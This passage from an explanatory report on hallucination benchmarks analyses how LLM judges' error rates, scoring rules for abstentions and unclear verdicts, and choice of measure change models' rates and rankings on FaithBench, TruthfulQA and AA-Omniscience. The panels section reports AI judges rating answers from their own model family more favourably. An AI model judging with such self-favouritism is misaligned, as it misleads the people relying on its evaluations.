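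| o3-mini (high effort) | Best of three plain prompts | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | Best of three plain prompts | 65.9% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Claim by claim | 66.7% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 52.6% |

The labels improved o3-mini's score by 15 points, but the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 61% with or without them. A judge apparently has to be fairly capable to benefit from them. The result also depends on whether borderline cases are included. When Tamber and colleagues counted benign and questionable summaries as hallucinated, o3-mini scored 77.6% with FaithJudge and 65.2% with a plain prompt.

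FaithJudge works only on articles that people have already labelled. A company that wants to test models on its own contracts or medical notes would have to pay for labelling first.

Tamber and colleagues also ranked the ten models by each method and compared the results with the human ranking, counting all three kinds of hallucination. Out of 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge's ranking had six inversions and the ranking on Vectara's HHEM leaderboard had 16. These correspond to a Kendall's tau of 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for the leaderboard. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would have 16 or fewer inversions about 15% of the time, and six or fewer about 0.1% of the time.

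The count of 16 inversions is less reliable than it appears. Bao and colleagues also list the ten models' places on Vectara's leaderboard and describe them as generally in line with the human ranking. When all three labels count, their table shows only five inversions, a tau of 0.78, and by that measure the leaderboard did as well as FaithJudge.

Bao and colleagues take the worst label any annotator gave a summary, while Tamber and colleagues require a majority. Requiring a majority lowers the share of hallucinated summaries only from 77% to 73%, so it seems unlikely to account for 11 extra inversions. The papers may also have used different versions of Vectara's ranking. Neither comparison is a clean test of HHEM, because the leaderboard ranks models on all its documents, whereas the annotators and FaithJudge graded summaries of only 75 difficult ones.

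### How a judge's errors change rates and rankings

Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is $r$. The judge flags a share $S$ of the hallucinated summaries, its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share $F$ of the faithful ones, its false-positive rate. The observed rate $o$ is then

$$o = S\,r + F\,(1-r) = F + (S-F)\,r$$

If $S$ and $F$ are the same for every model, and $S$ is greater than $F$, the observed rate rises with the true rate. The published rates may be badly wrong, but the models are still ranked correctly, apart from sampling error.

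Gaps between models shrink, however, because the formula multiplies them by $S-F$, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At FaithJudge's balanced accuracy of 84%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.8 points. At the 55.3% that HHEM-2.1 scored on FaithBench, it appears as 1.1 points. Sampling error doesn't shrink in the same way, so HHEM-2.1 would need roughly 40 times as many summaries as FaithJudge to detect the same difference. A poor judge can therefore rank models in the wrong order by chance, even if its error rates are the same for every model.

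The formula also explains why FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than people called unwanted. A judge with the same error rates for every model would produce this pattern, so it need not mean that FaithJudge favours those three. Across all ten models, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and 99 of the other 354 (28%). A judge with those rates reports too low a figure for any model whose true rate is above 60% and too high a figure for any model below that. Command-R, Mistral and Qwen have the three highest unwanted rates in FaithBench, all above 60%.

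Unequal errors are more serious, because they can reverse the order however many summaries the judge reads. Suppose the judge catches 70% of both models' hallucinations but raises more false alarms about model A:

| Model | True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 70% | 10% | 3.5% + 9.5% = 13.0% |
| B | 7% | 70% | 3% | 4.9% + 2.8% = 7.7% |

Model A appears to hallucinate far more than Model B, although it hallucinates less. This might happen if the judge mistakes A's freer rewording or correct inferences for hallucinations. A false-positive rate of just over 4.4% for A would be enough to rank it below B.

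False positives matter this much because the true hallucination rates are low. At a true rate of 5%, 95 of every 100 summaries are faithful, and the judge could wrongly flag any of them. Differences in sensitivity have less effect. If both models had a false-positive rate of 3%, a judge that caught 95% of A's hallucinations would reverse the order only if it caught fewer than 69% of B's. On difficult material like FaithBench, where about half the summaries contain hallucinations, sensitivity matters about as much as false positives.

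A benchmark's maker who knows the error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

$$r = \frac{o-F}{S-F}$$

To rank the models correctly, though, the maker needs each model's own error rates. Using the average false-positive rate of 6.5% for both models in the example would give 10.2% for A and 1.9% for B, which is still the wrong order. Measuring the error rates separately requires people to label a large sample of each model's summaries. With 200 faithful summaries, an estimated false-positive rate of 3% has a standard error of 1.2 points, almost as large as the 1.4-point difference that reverses A and B.

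Changing the judge affects some models' scores more than others. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks image-reading models about objects that may not be in the picture. Its original judge was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini regraded the same answers from ten models, the leader, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, lost 0.8 points and stayed first, but Seed-2.0-Lite lost 4.6. Seed-2.0-Lite often pointed out that the object was missing and then described the position of something else, which GPT-5.4-mini graded more strictly. Other models lost fewer points, presumably because they answered this way less often.

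### Tests on other tasks

The largest comparison of hallucination metrics, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers conversation and question answering. It tests six types of metric across four datasets and 37 models, which range from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The metrics include counts of shared words, trained classifiers, GPT-4 as a judge and a combination of several metrics.

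The metrics mostly correlated weakly with one another. On one dataset, a metric called UniEval consistency tended to disagree with GPT-4. GPT-4 matched human labels best on average, but not on every dataset. Critic, a classifier trained on conversations, beat GPT-4 on two of the three conversation sets from a benchmark called Begin, but did worse than chance on both sets from another benchmark, HaluEval.

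High agreement could also be misleading. On two of the Begin sets, UniEval consistency and a text-similarity metric agreed on more than 80% of the labels they got right because both labeled every response a hallucination. Most responses in those sets were hallucinated, so both metrics looked accurate.

These results concern individual responses, so they don't directly measure whether models would change rank. But Kulkarni and colleagues also found that some metrics led to opposite conclusions about models. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which earned them poor scores on the text-similarity metric but good ones from GPT-4 and Critic. The measured effect of model size also depended on the metric. Five of nine metrics, including GPT-4, showed a statistically significant effect on both datasets where the researchers tested this, and the other four did so on only one.

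A judge's accuracy on one benchmark may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 model judges. The judges were asked to choose the better of two answers, not to find hallucinations. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks.

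Norman and colleagues warn against relying on raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which a judge matches people. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is how often the judge and people would match if both were guessing. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 85%, but its kappa was 0.51. Chance explains only part of this gap, although the paper gives it as the reason. If guessing among "first", "second" and "tie" were right a third of the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because the kappa apparently includes comparisons that people called ties, which the 85% leaves out.

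Running a judge repeatedly doesn't reveal its biases either. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 0.99 for consistency across repeated runs. Yet when they saw each pair of answers in both orders, Qwen chose the answer in its favored position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. A hallucination judge that sees one answer at a time can't have this bias, but it could make some other mistake just as consistently.

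Rankings can stay nearly the same even when judges often disagree about individual answers. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Agnimo, Korba and colleagues tested 46 ways of predicting when a model is wrong, such as using the probability it assigned to its own words. They ranked the methods using labels from a Llama 3.1 judge, then ranked them again using Qwen2.5's labels for the same answers. Across nine combinations of task and model, the two rankings had Spearman correlations between 0.906 and 0.995, even though the judges gave the same label only 71.86% of the time for one model's long answers.

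That result ranks prediction methods, not language models. Every method is scored against the same labels, so a judge's mistakes tend to blur the differences between methods without favouring any of them. In a ranking of language models, the judge's mistakes can favour some models, because each model writes its own answers and the judge may label some models' answers more accurately than others'.

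Agnimo and colleagues give figures for three language models on short questions about Wikipedia articles. Each judge set aside answers it classed as abstentions or could not assess. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for 2,000 questions.

| Model | Wrong, as a share of graded answers: Llama judge | Qwen judge | Wrong, as a share of all questions: Llama judge | Qwen judge |
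|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 89.6% | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.9% | 84.0% | 83.6% | 72.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.2% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 79.8% |

As a share of graded answers, Mistral has the lowest error rate under the Llama judge and Llama 2 13B has the lowest under the Qwen judge, but both gaps are within sampling error. The choice of denominator affects the order more. Whichever judge does the grading, Llama 2 7B has the highest error rate as a share of graded answers and the lowest as a share of all questions. The choice of judge also changed how many answers counted, since the Qwen judge set aside 511 of Llama 2 7B's answers and the Llama judge set aside only 233.

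Two recent benchmarks outside text hallucination gave similar results. For *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on research tasks, judges from DeepSeek and Alibaba agreed in 93% of 9,874 pairs of verdicts, a kappa of 0.72. DeepSeek's judge marked 18% of the items as failures and Alibaba's marked 12%. Across seven models and three judges, the average Spearman rank correlation was 0.95 for one measure and 0.90 for another. With seven models, 0.95 corresponds to one or two swaps between neighbours in the ranking, and 0.90 to two or three.

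*Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests models on personalized questions involving text, images and sound, also found that changing the judge affected scores more than the main ranking of 11 models. A second ranking, based only on answerable questions, was less stable. The main ranking may have held up better partly because a fixed keyword search graded the unanswerable questions, so changing the judge could not affect those results.

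### Panels and favouritism

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models' answers stick to a long document. To reduce the risk of bias when a model judges its own answers, it used three judges from competing companies: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the judges scored their own answers 3.23% higher than other models' answers.

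A panel of three judges reduces this favouritism but doesn't remove it. If the panel averages its judges' scores, a model favoured by one judge keeps about a third of the advantage, or roughly 1%. Models from other companies with a judge on the panel get a similar boost, but those from companies without one don't. That difference could change the rankings when scores are close.

Jacovi and colleagues checked their ranking by merging six separate rankings, one from each of three judges on each of two sets of questions. For each pair of models, they counted which model placed higher in more of the six. The merged ranking exactly matched the ranking by average score. The order was therefore not a result of averaging the scores, but the individual judges could still have disagreed with one another.

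The higher scores alone also don't prove favouritism, since the judge's own model may really give better answers. A fairer test compares a judge's verdicts on its own family (models from the same developer) with other judges' verdicts on the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) did this for Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, with judges choosing between pairs of answers. Each judge supported its own family more than the other three judges did. For example, Gemma's support for its own family was 0.54, against 0.46 from the others. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for the quality, length and similarity of the answers.

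Favouritism of this size doesn't always change the ranking. In *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models develop research ideas through questioning, each judge rated its own model family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.4 still came first under every judge, and the Qwen judge ranked its own family last.

Some panels show no favouritism. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, used judges from Anthropic, Meta and Google to score 25 models, 11 of which came from the judges' own families. The researchers rescored each of those 11 without the judge from its own family. Removing a lenient judge lowers any model's score, which could be mistaken for evidence of favouritism, so they adjusted for each judge's general leniency. They found no sign that judges favoured models from their own families.

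Tamber and colleagues give a small example from hallucination testing. Three models each judged all three models' answers to the same 511 items:

| Model tested | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 (10.2%) | 31 (6.1%) | 71 (13.9%) |
| o3-mini | 64 (12.5%) | 29 (5.7%) | 94 (18.4%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 (20.5%) | 72 (14.1%) | 110 (21.5%) |

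The hallucination rates vary much more between judges than the ranking does. o3-mini's rate is more than three times as high under the Llama judge as under the Gemini judge, but the only change in ranking is that the top two models swap places, over a difference of two answers. None of the three judges ranked itself first. Llama may still have judged its own answers more leniently. Compared with the o3-mini judge, it found 30 more hallucinations in o3-mini's answers and 19 more in Gemini's, but only five more in its own.

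Adding judges improves accuracy only modestly. A majority vote of these three beat o3-mini alone on three of four sets of human-labelled answers, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, and did worse on the fourth. In an earlier test on FaithBench, panels of three and four judges reached about 80%, compared with 84% for o3-mini alone. Tamber and colleagues kept a single judge to save money.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains mathematically why larger panels run into a limit. Suppose $N$ models are equally good and a panel of $k$ judges scores them all. One will come first by luck and the judges' tastes, so its score will overstate its quality. The average overstatement is

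$$m_N\sqrt{\sigma_\beta^2\,\rho + \frac{\sigma_\beta^2(1-\rho)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{k}}$$

Here $\sigma_\beta$ is the size of the judges' biases towards particular models, $\rho$ is how much the judges share those biases, and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the random error in each score. The factor $m_N$ grows with the number of models and is about 1.87 for 20 models. Adding judges shrinks the second term under the root but not the first.

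The paper's example has 20 models and random error twice the size of the judges' biases ($\sigma_\varepsilon = 1$, $\sigma_\beta = 0.5$). With a single judge, the winner's score is 2.09 too high on a log-odds scale. Ten judges with unrelated biases reduce the excess to 0.66. If the judges' biases have a correlation of 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more can't bring it below 0.89. Judges from another family help only if they differ enough from the existing ones without being much more biased.

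Hallucination detectors seem to share some errors. Most of those tested on FaithBench failed in the same direction, by passing unwanted hallucinations as consistent. Even a large panel of such detectors would report hallucination rates that are too low.

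## TruthfulQA scored six ways: refusals, abstentions and unclear verdicts

When a judge can't decide whether an answer contains a hallucination, the benchmark's maker has to choose how to count that answer, and the choice can greatly affect the results. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks*, a 2026 preprint, tested five models on 790 questions from TruthfulQA, an older test, and scored the 3,950 responses under three sets of rules. The overall hallucination rate for the same responses ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending on the rules.

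### What TruthfulQA asks

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics that some people get wrong because they believe a myth. Under its strict standard of truth, a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as that Libras have friendly personalities, counts as false. The researchers tried many of the questions on GPT-3, a leading model at the time, and dropped those it consistently got right.

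TruthfulQA is no longer a hard test for the best models. In 2025, its makers released a version that offers one right and one wrong answer to each question. In their post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on it. That version has 790 questions, so the preprint presumably used the same revised list. Under Bang and colleagues' narrow definition, TruthfulQA isn't really a hallucination benchmark, because many of the errors it provokes come from the training data. This matters less in a study of scoring rules than in one meant to help people choose a model.

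The original benchmark counts abstentions such as "I don't know" and "No comment" as truthful because they assert nothing false. A model that answered "No comment" every time would get a perfect truthfulness score, so Lin and colleagues also scored whether each answer was informative. GPT-3 with its best prompt was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both on 87%.

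The researchers also had a rule for unclear statements. Each statement received a truth score between 0 and 1, and for the main results they used a cut-off to label each one "true" or "false". This gives every answer a verdict but hides how many were close calls.

### Three kinds of response that are hard to count

The preprint distinguishes epistemic abstentions, policy refusals and judge-ambiguous responses. Suppose a model is asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. "I don't know" is an epistemic abstention, and "I can't give medical advice" is a policy refusal. If the model replies that many people warn against the habit and that joints wear out over time, a judge may be unable to tell whether the reply endorses the myth.

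An abstention contains no false statement, so it isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, but counting it as a success rewards models for saying little. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, found the opposite problem in many popular benchmarks. Of the ten it examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gave very little.

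A policy refusal reflects the developer's rules more than the model's knowledge, which is a reason to leave it out of the calculation. But leaving refusals out removes more questions for some models than for others. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models that read text and images notice flaws in their inputs, refusal rates on the flawed inputs ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%.

Unclear responses need their own scoring rule because they may well contain a false statement that the judge failed to identify. In the preprint, they account for the entire difference between the lowest and highest overall hallucination rates. The lowest rate, 8.9%, includes only responses in which the judge clearly identified a hallucination. The highest, 31.3%, also includes the 22.4% of responses that the judge found unclear. Abstentions and policy refusals add nothing to the difference, so both scoring rules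 presumably count them as free of hallucination.

Dropping the unclear responses, as Vectara does with refusals, gives a score between these extremes. The table shows how each rule would change the preprint's totals. The counts and the middle rate are calculated from the preprint's percentages.

| Unclear responses | Hallucinations | Responses in the denominator | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
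| Count as fine | 352 | 3,950 | 8.9% |
| Leave out | 352 | 3,065 | 11.5% |
| Count as hallucinated | 1,236 | 3,950 | 31.3% |

Dropping unclear responses produces the same hallucination rate as assuming that they contain hallucinations as often as clear ones do, which is 11.5% of the time. If judges struggle most with bad answers, that figure is far too low for the unclear responses.

### What people found in the unclear responses

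Three annotators examined 100 of the roughly 885 ambiguous responses to find out what the judge had missed, and found hallucinations in 77% of the sample. If the same share holds for the rest, the overall rate is 8.9% plus 77% of 22.4%, or 26.1%, about three times the lowest figure.

The preprint calls 26.1% the ground-truth rate, which is too strong. With 100 responses, the 77% has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points, so the overall rate could be from about 24% to 28% from sampling error alone. The calculation also assumes that every clear verdict is correct. The judge found no hallucination in about 69% of the responses. If it missed one in a tenth of those, the true rate would be about 33%, higher than the rate under the strictest regime. False alarms among the clear hallucinations would lower the figure by at most 8.9 points.

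People can also disagree about TruthfulQA's answers. Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and the researcher disagreed with them on seven. They suspected that some of those disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

Even so, the check is strong evidence against treating unclear responses as fine. That rule would be roughly right only if nearly all of them were harmless, and correcting an error of eight or even 20 points in the annotators' figure would still leave the harmless share far below that level.

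### How unclear verdicts can reverse two models

The judge labelled 34% of the responses from Meta's Llama 70B ambiguous, against 12.5% of those from Claude Sonnet, so the lenient rule excuses far more of Llama's answers. The choice of rule would raise or lower all the rates together if every model had the same share of unclear responses and the same share of those were hallucinations.

Suppose a judge finds clear hallucinations in a share $h$ of a model's responses and can't decide about a share $u$. If a fraction $w$ of the unclear responses count as hallucinations, the model's rate is

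$$r = h + w\,u$$

The lenient rule sets $w$ to 0 and the strict rule sets it to 1. Two invented models, P and Q, show what happens in between:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clear hallucinations | 12% | 9% |
| Unclear responses | 10% | 30% |
| Rate if unclear responses are fine | 12% | **9%** |
| Rate if they are left out | 13.3% | **12.9%** |
| Rate if 77% of them are hallucinated | **19.7%** | 32.1% |
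| Rate if all of them are hallucinated | **22%** | 39% |

Q has the lower rate under the lenient rule and P has it under the strict one. They swap places where their rates are equal:

$$w = \frac{h_P-h_Q}{u_Q-u_P} = \frac{0.12-0.09}{0.30-0.10} = 0.15$$

So Q is the better model only if fewer than 15% of the unclear responses contain hallucinations. A small sample of human labels could settle this, because 77% is far from the 15% break-even point. If the break-even point were 70%, it would take many more labels.

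Counting 77% of unclear responses as hallucinations adds 26 points to Llama 70B's hallucination rate and fewer than ten to Claude Sonnet's. The true share may differ between the two models, and the annotators' sample is too small to tell. If the sample were split evenly, it would contain only 20 responses from each model, and an estimate of 77% from 20 responses has a margin of error of about 18 points. But as long as more than 37% of Llama's unclear responses were hallucinated, its correction would be larger than Claude Sonnet's, even if all of Claude Sonnet's unclear responses were hallucinated.

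The researchers describe this as a bias against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But with five models, it is hard to tell whether the bias comes from being open-weight or from other differences, such as age or writing style. The direction of the bias also depends on the scoring rule. Lenient scoring understates Llama's errors, while strict scoring overstates them, since some of its unclear answers are presumably fine.

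### Five changes of order

When the researchers repeated the scoring with Claude as a second judge, it marked 13.7% of responses as ambiguous, compared with 22.4% for the original judge. Claude isn't necessarily more accurate, since it could have given definite but wrong verdicts on answers that the original judge left open. Across the six combinations of two judges and three regimes, GPT-4o's hallucination rate varied from 7.2% to 27.8% and Llama 70B's from 9.8% to 43.8%.

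The ranking of the five models changed five times across the six conditions. If this counts changes from one condition to the next, the order changed every time. Each change could be as small as two adjacent models swapping places, which would leave Kendall's tau at 0.8, or as large as a complete reversal. The number of changes is therefore good evidence that the exact order depends on the scoring, but weak evidence that a good model under one rule becomes a bad one under another.

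Some of the swaps may also involve models whose rates were too close to separate. GPT-4o's lowest rate is 2.6 points below Llama's lowest. If both rates come from the same condition and the models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of that gap is about 1.4 points, which puts the gap barely within sampling error. The gap between their highest rates is 16 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. Lenient scoring seems to bring the models' rates closer together, so small differences in how a judge treats them can change the order.

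One of the judges is a Claude model, so it might grade Claude Sonnet's vaguer answers more leniently. Such leniency probably doesn't explain the gap between Llama's 34% and Claude Sonnet's 12.5%, because those shares fit the other judge's overall figure of 22.4% better than the Claude judge's 13.7%. It could still have affected the models' order in the three conditions that the Claude judge graded.

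As with DistressBench, though, judges don't always give higher scores to models from their own family. In *MMPCBench*, a Gemini judge gave three GPT models and a Claude model their highest scores for diagnosing flaws, and the ranking stayed much the same when the researchers left out judges from each model's own family. The same test on the preprint's data would mean ranking Claude Sonnet by the other judge alone.

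The results may not carry over to other kinds of question either. A model asked about a myth may mention and qualify it without quite rejecting it, which is less likely when the answer is a single number. But the judges in Agnimo and colleagues' study also left many answers to short Wikipedia questions unscored, so large unscored shares aren't unique to TruthfulQA.

### Other tests of scoring on TruthfulQA

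An independent study, *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026), found a similar sensitivity to judges and refusals. It tested ways of making a model more truthful by changing how it picks its words. The scores compare versions of one model, Llama-3-8B, by the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

| Judge | Ordinary model | With a trained adapter | Difference |
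|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama 70B, with a detailed grading prompt | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Qwen 235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

The adapter is a small added component that adjusts the model's choice of words. It makes almost no difference to the score with Llama as judge, but lowers it by 21 points with Qwen as judge. Sun also found that the adapter's one-point advantage became a 2.2-point disadvantage when refusals were left out. Those two differences are small enough to be noise, but the 21-point drop is not.

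Contrastive decoding, another method in the same study, steers a model away from words that a weaker model would also favour. With abstentions counted as true, it raised the share of true answers from 66% to 93%. But the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 59% to 57%, because the model had become more cautious without becoming more accurate. This version would rank far ahead of the original on a leaderboard that scored only truth, but level or slightly behind if the leaderboard also required answers to be informative.

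Multiple-choice questions avoid unclear verdicts because a program can mark them without interpreting free text. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form for this reason. However, Bang and colleagues warn that more than 200 answers marked wrong in one version of this form may be correct.

Models can also score well on multiple choice by using clues in how the answers are written. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that a simple classifier could pick the true answer in the two-choice version 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. It used features such as length, hedging and whether the answer opened with a negation. 25% of the true answers opened that way, compared with 6% of the false ones. The researchers dropped 314 of the 790 questions to remove most of these clues.

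Discarding 40% of the test had a modest effect on the ranking. Across 14 open-weight models, Spearman's rho between the full and reduced versions was 0.915 and Kendall's tau was 0.827, which means that about eight of the 91 pairs of models swapped order. A program marked every answer the same way both times. Some agreement is inevitable because the two versions share 476 questions.

### Whether a range is enough

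The preprint recommends scoring every model under all three regimes, using two judges and having people resolve the disputed cases. Each model's hallucination rate would then be a range instead of a single number. The preprint also proposes "epistemic routing" as another way to verify answers.

Reporting a range is less misleading than reporting 8.9% alone, and it would show a hospital that its staff might have to catch three or four times as many errors as the lowest figure implies. The range isn't a confidence interval, though, and the true rate needn't be near the middle. In this study, the estimate from the human check is about three-quarters of the way up. The true rate could also be above the top of the range, because the judge can clear answers that contain hallucinations.

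Ranges are even less useful for ranking. GPT-4o's range of 7.2% to 27.8% overlaps heavily with Llama's 9.8% to 43.8%, but GPT-4o must still have beaten Llama where GPT-4o had its lowest rate, since Llama never scored below 9.8%, and where Llama had its highest, since GPT-4o never went above 27.8%. GPT-4o may have won all six conditions or lost some of the others, and a buyer needs both models' rates for each condition to tell.

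Better still, benchmarks could publish the counts behind the rates, showing how many of each model's responses were correct, hallucinated, abstentions, policy refusals or unclear. Readers could then apply the scoring rule that suits their purpose. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* does part of this by reporting coverage, the share of questions a model answers, alongside its error rate on those questions. Releasing the responses as well would let others try a different judge.

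Human labels could also narrow the range. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a statistical correction for judges that approve too many answers. The researchers calibrated it on human labels for five models' output, and the largest remaining error was 1.2%, half that of the best panel of judges. The labelling took about 200 person-hours. But the task was giving feedback on faulty Python programs, so a hallucination benchmark would need its own labels, including some for responses on which its judge gave a clear verdict.

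## AA-Omniscience: a new grader, new questions and competing measures

In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were almost level on AA-Omniscience's main score, at 46.1 and 46.3. But Argon's hallucination rate was 4.3%, while Fable 5.1's was 70.0%. Both measures are calculated from the same graded answers and differ only in how they combine the grades.

AA-Omniscience's closed-book questions have short reference answers, so its grader should have fewer unclear responses to classify than a judge of summaries or of replies about popular myths. The ranking still depends heavily on the choice of measure. In 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the grader and, less than three months later, halved the number of questions. These changes allow rough before-and-after comparisons.

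### Three measures from four verdicts

The grader's four verdicts (correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted) produce three measures. One is the hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among those that aren't fully correct. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $n$ the number of questions, the other two are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad \text{Net Score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{n}$$

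Net Score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Abstentions and partially correct answers count as zero. The score runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues adapted it from a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues, *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, which left open the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues made the penalty equal to the reward for a right answer.

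Accuracy and the hallucination rate together determine Net Score. With the two written as fractions, $A$ and $H$,

$$\text{Net Score} = 100\,\bigl(A - H(1-A)\bigr)$$

The hallucination rate applies only to the share of questions that the model didn't get right, $1-A$. For Fable 5.1 that share is 31.6%, and 70.0% of it is about 22% of all questions. For Argon it is 51.7%, and 4.3% of that is about 2%. Fable 5.1 gives about ten times as many wrong answers as Argon, although its hallucination rate is about 16 times as high. It also gives far more right answers, which is why the Net Scores are so close.

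The next table adds Command A+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. The accuracies and hallucination rates for Argon and Fable 5.1, and the hallucination rate for Command A+, come from a secondary compilation of the board's results. Command A+'s approximate accuracy and the other rows are calculated.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions (accuracy) | 48.3% | 68.4% | about 10% |
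| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 2.2% | 22.1% | about 12% |
| Abstentions and partial answers | 49.5% | 9.5% | about 78% |
| Hallucination rate | 4.3% | 70.0% | 13.9% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 4.4% | 24.4% | about 56% |
| Net Score | 46.1 | 46.3 | about −3 |

Command A+ has a much lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.1 because it declines most of the questions it can't answer. When it does answer, it is wrong more often than right, while Fable 5.1 is right about three times in four.

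The share of definite answers that are wrong, shown in the second-last row, matters most to someone reading a definite answer. The hallucination rate matters most to someone who knows that a model lacks the right answer and wants to know whether it will decline to answer. Wrong answers as a share of all questions matter most to a company that must correct every error. Argon does best on all three measures. Fable 5.1's definite answers are less likely to be wrong than Command A+'s, but Command A+ has a lower hallucination rate and fewer wrong answers overall.

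The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Google taught Argon the answers to half of the questions on which it now abstains or is only partially correct, and nothing else changed. It would make as many mistakes as before, but the share of questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is the rate's denominator, would fall from 52% to about 27%. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 4.3% to about 8%.

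A model that answers very few questions correctly can still have a low hallucination rate. On the March 2026 board from Jackson and colleagues, Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million parameters, answered 52 of the 6,000 questions correctly and 1,931 incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was 32.5%, the fifth lowest among the models with exact figures. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had the highest accuracy on the board, had a rate of 90.9%.

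### The leaders from launch to December

A different model led on each measure from the start. When Jackson and colleagues announced the benchmark in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest hallucination rate and Claude 4.1 Opus the highest Omniscience Index. Haiku's hallucination rate was 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 4.8 on the Index, and only GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 also scored above zero.

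Scores rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in March 2026 with 33, and GPT-6 Astra led the September board with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the board's page in early December, gives these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Claude Fable 5.2, max effort: 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, extra-high effort: 65 | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort: 64 |
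| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2, max effort: 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, extra-high effort: 78% | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort: 77% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort: 4% | Gemini 4 Argon, high effort: 4% | LFM3-1.7B: 8% |

Fable 5.2, at three reasoning settings, takes the top places for both Net Score and accuracy. At max effort, it has a Net Score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, roughly 14 times Argon's. A headline could correctly call it the most reliable model on the board or say that when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

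A ranking by hallucination rate also needs checking for odd entries. In March, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first in the highlights on Jackson and colleagues' board with a rate of 0%, although its rate at launch was 48%. The model is missing from the page's list of exact rates, so the zero was probably a missing value. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues' summary of that board lists no tiny model among the leaders for accuracy or the Index.

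Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, uses accuracy and hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience instead of Net Score. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With the November figures, Argon and Fable 5.1 tie on Net Score, but Argon would earn 9.6 of these 15 points and Fable 5.1 would earn 8.3. A model that refused every question would earn 5 of the 15 points and have a Net Score of 0.

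### The new grader in August

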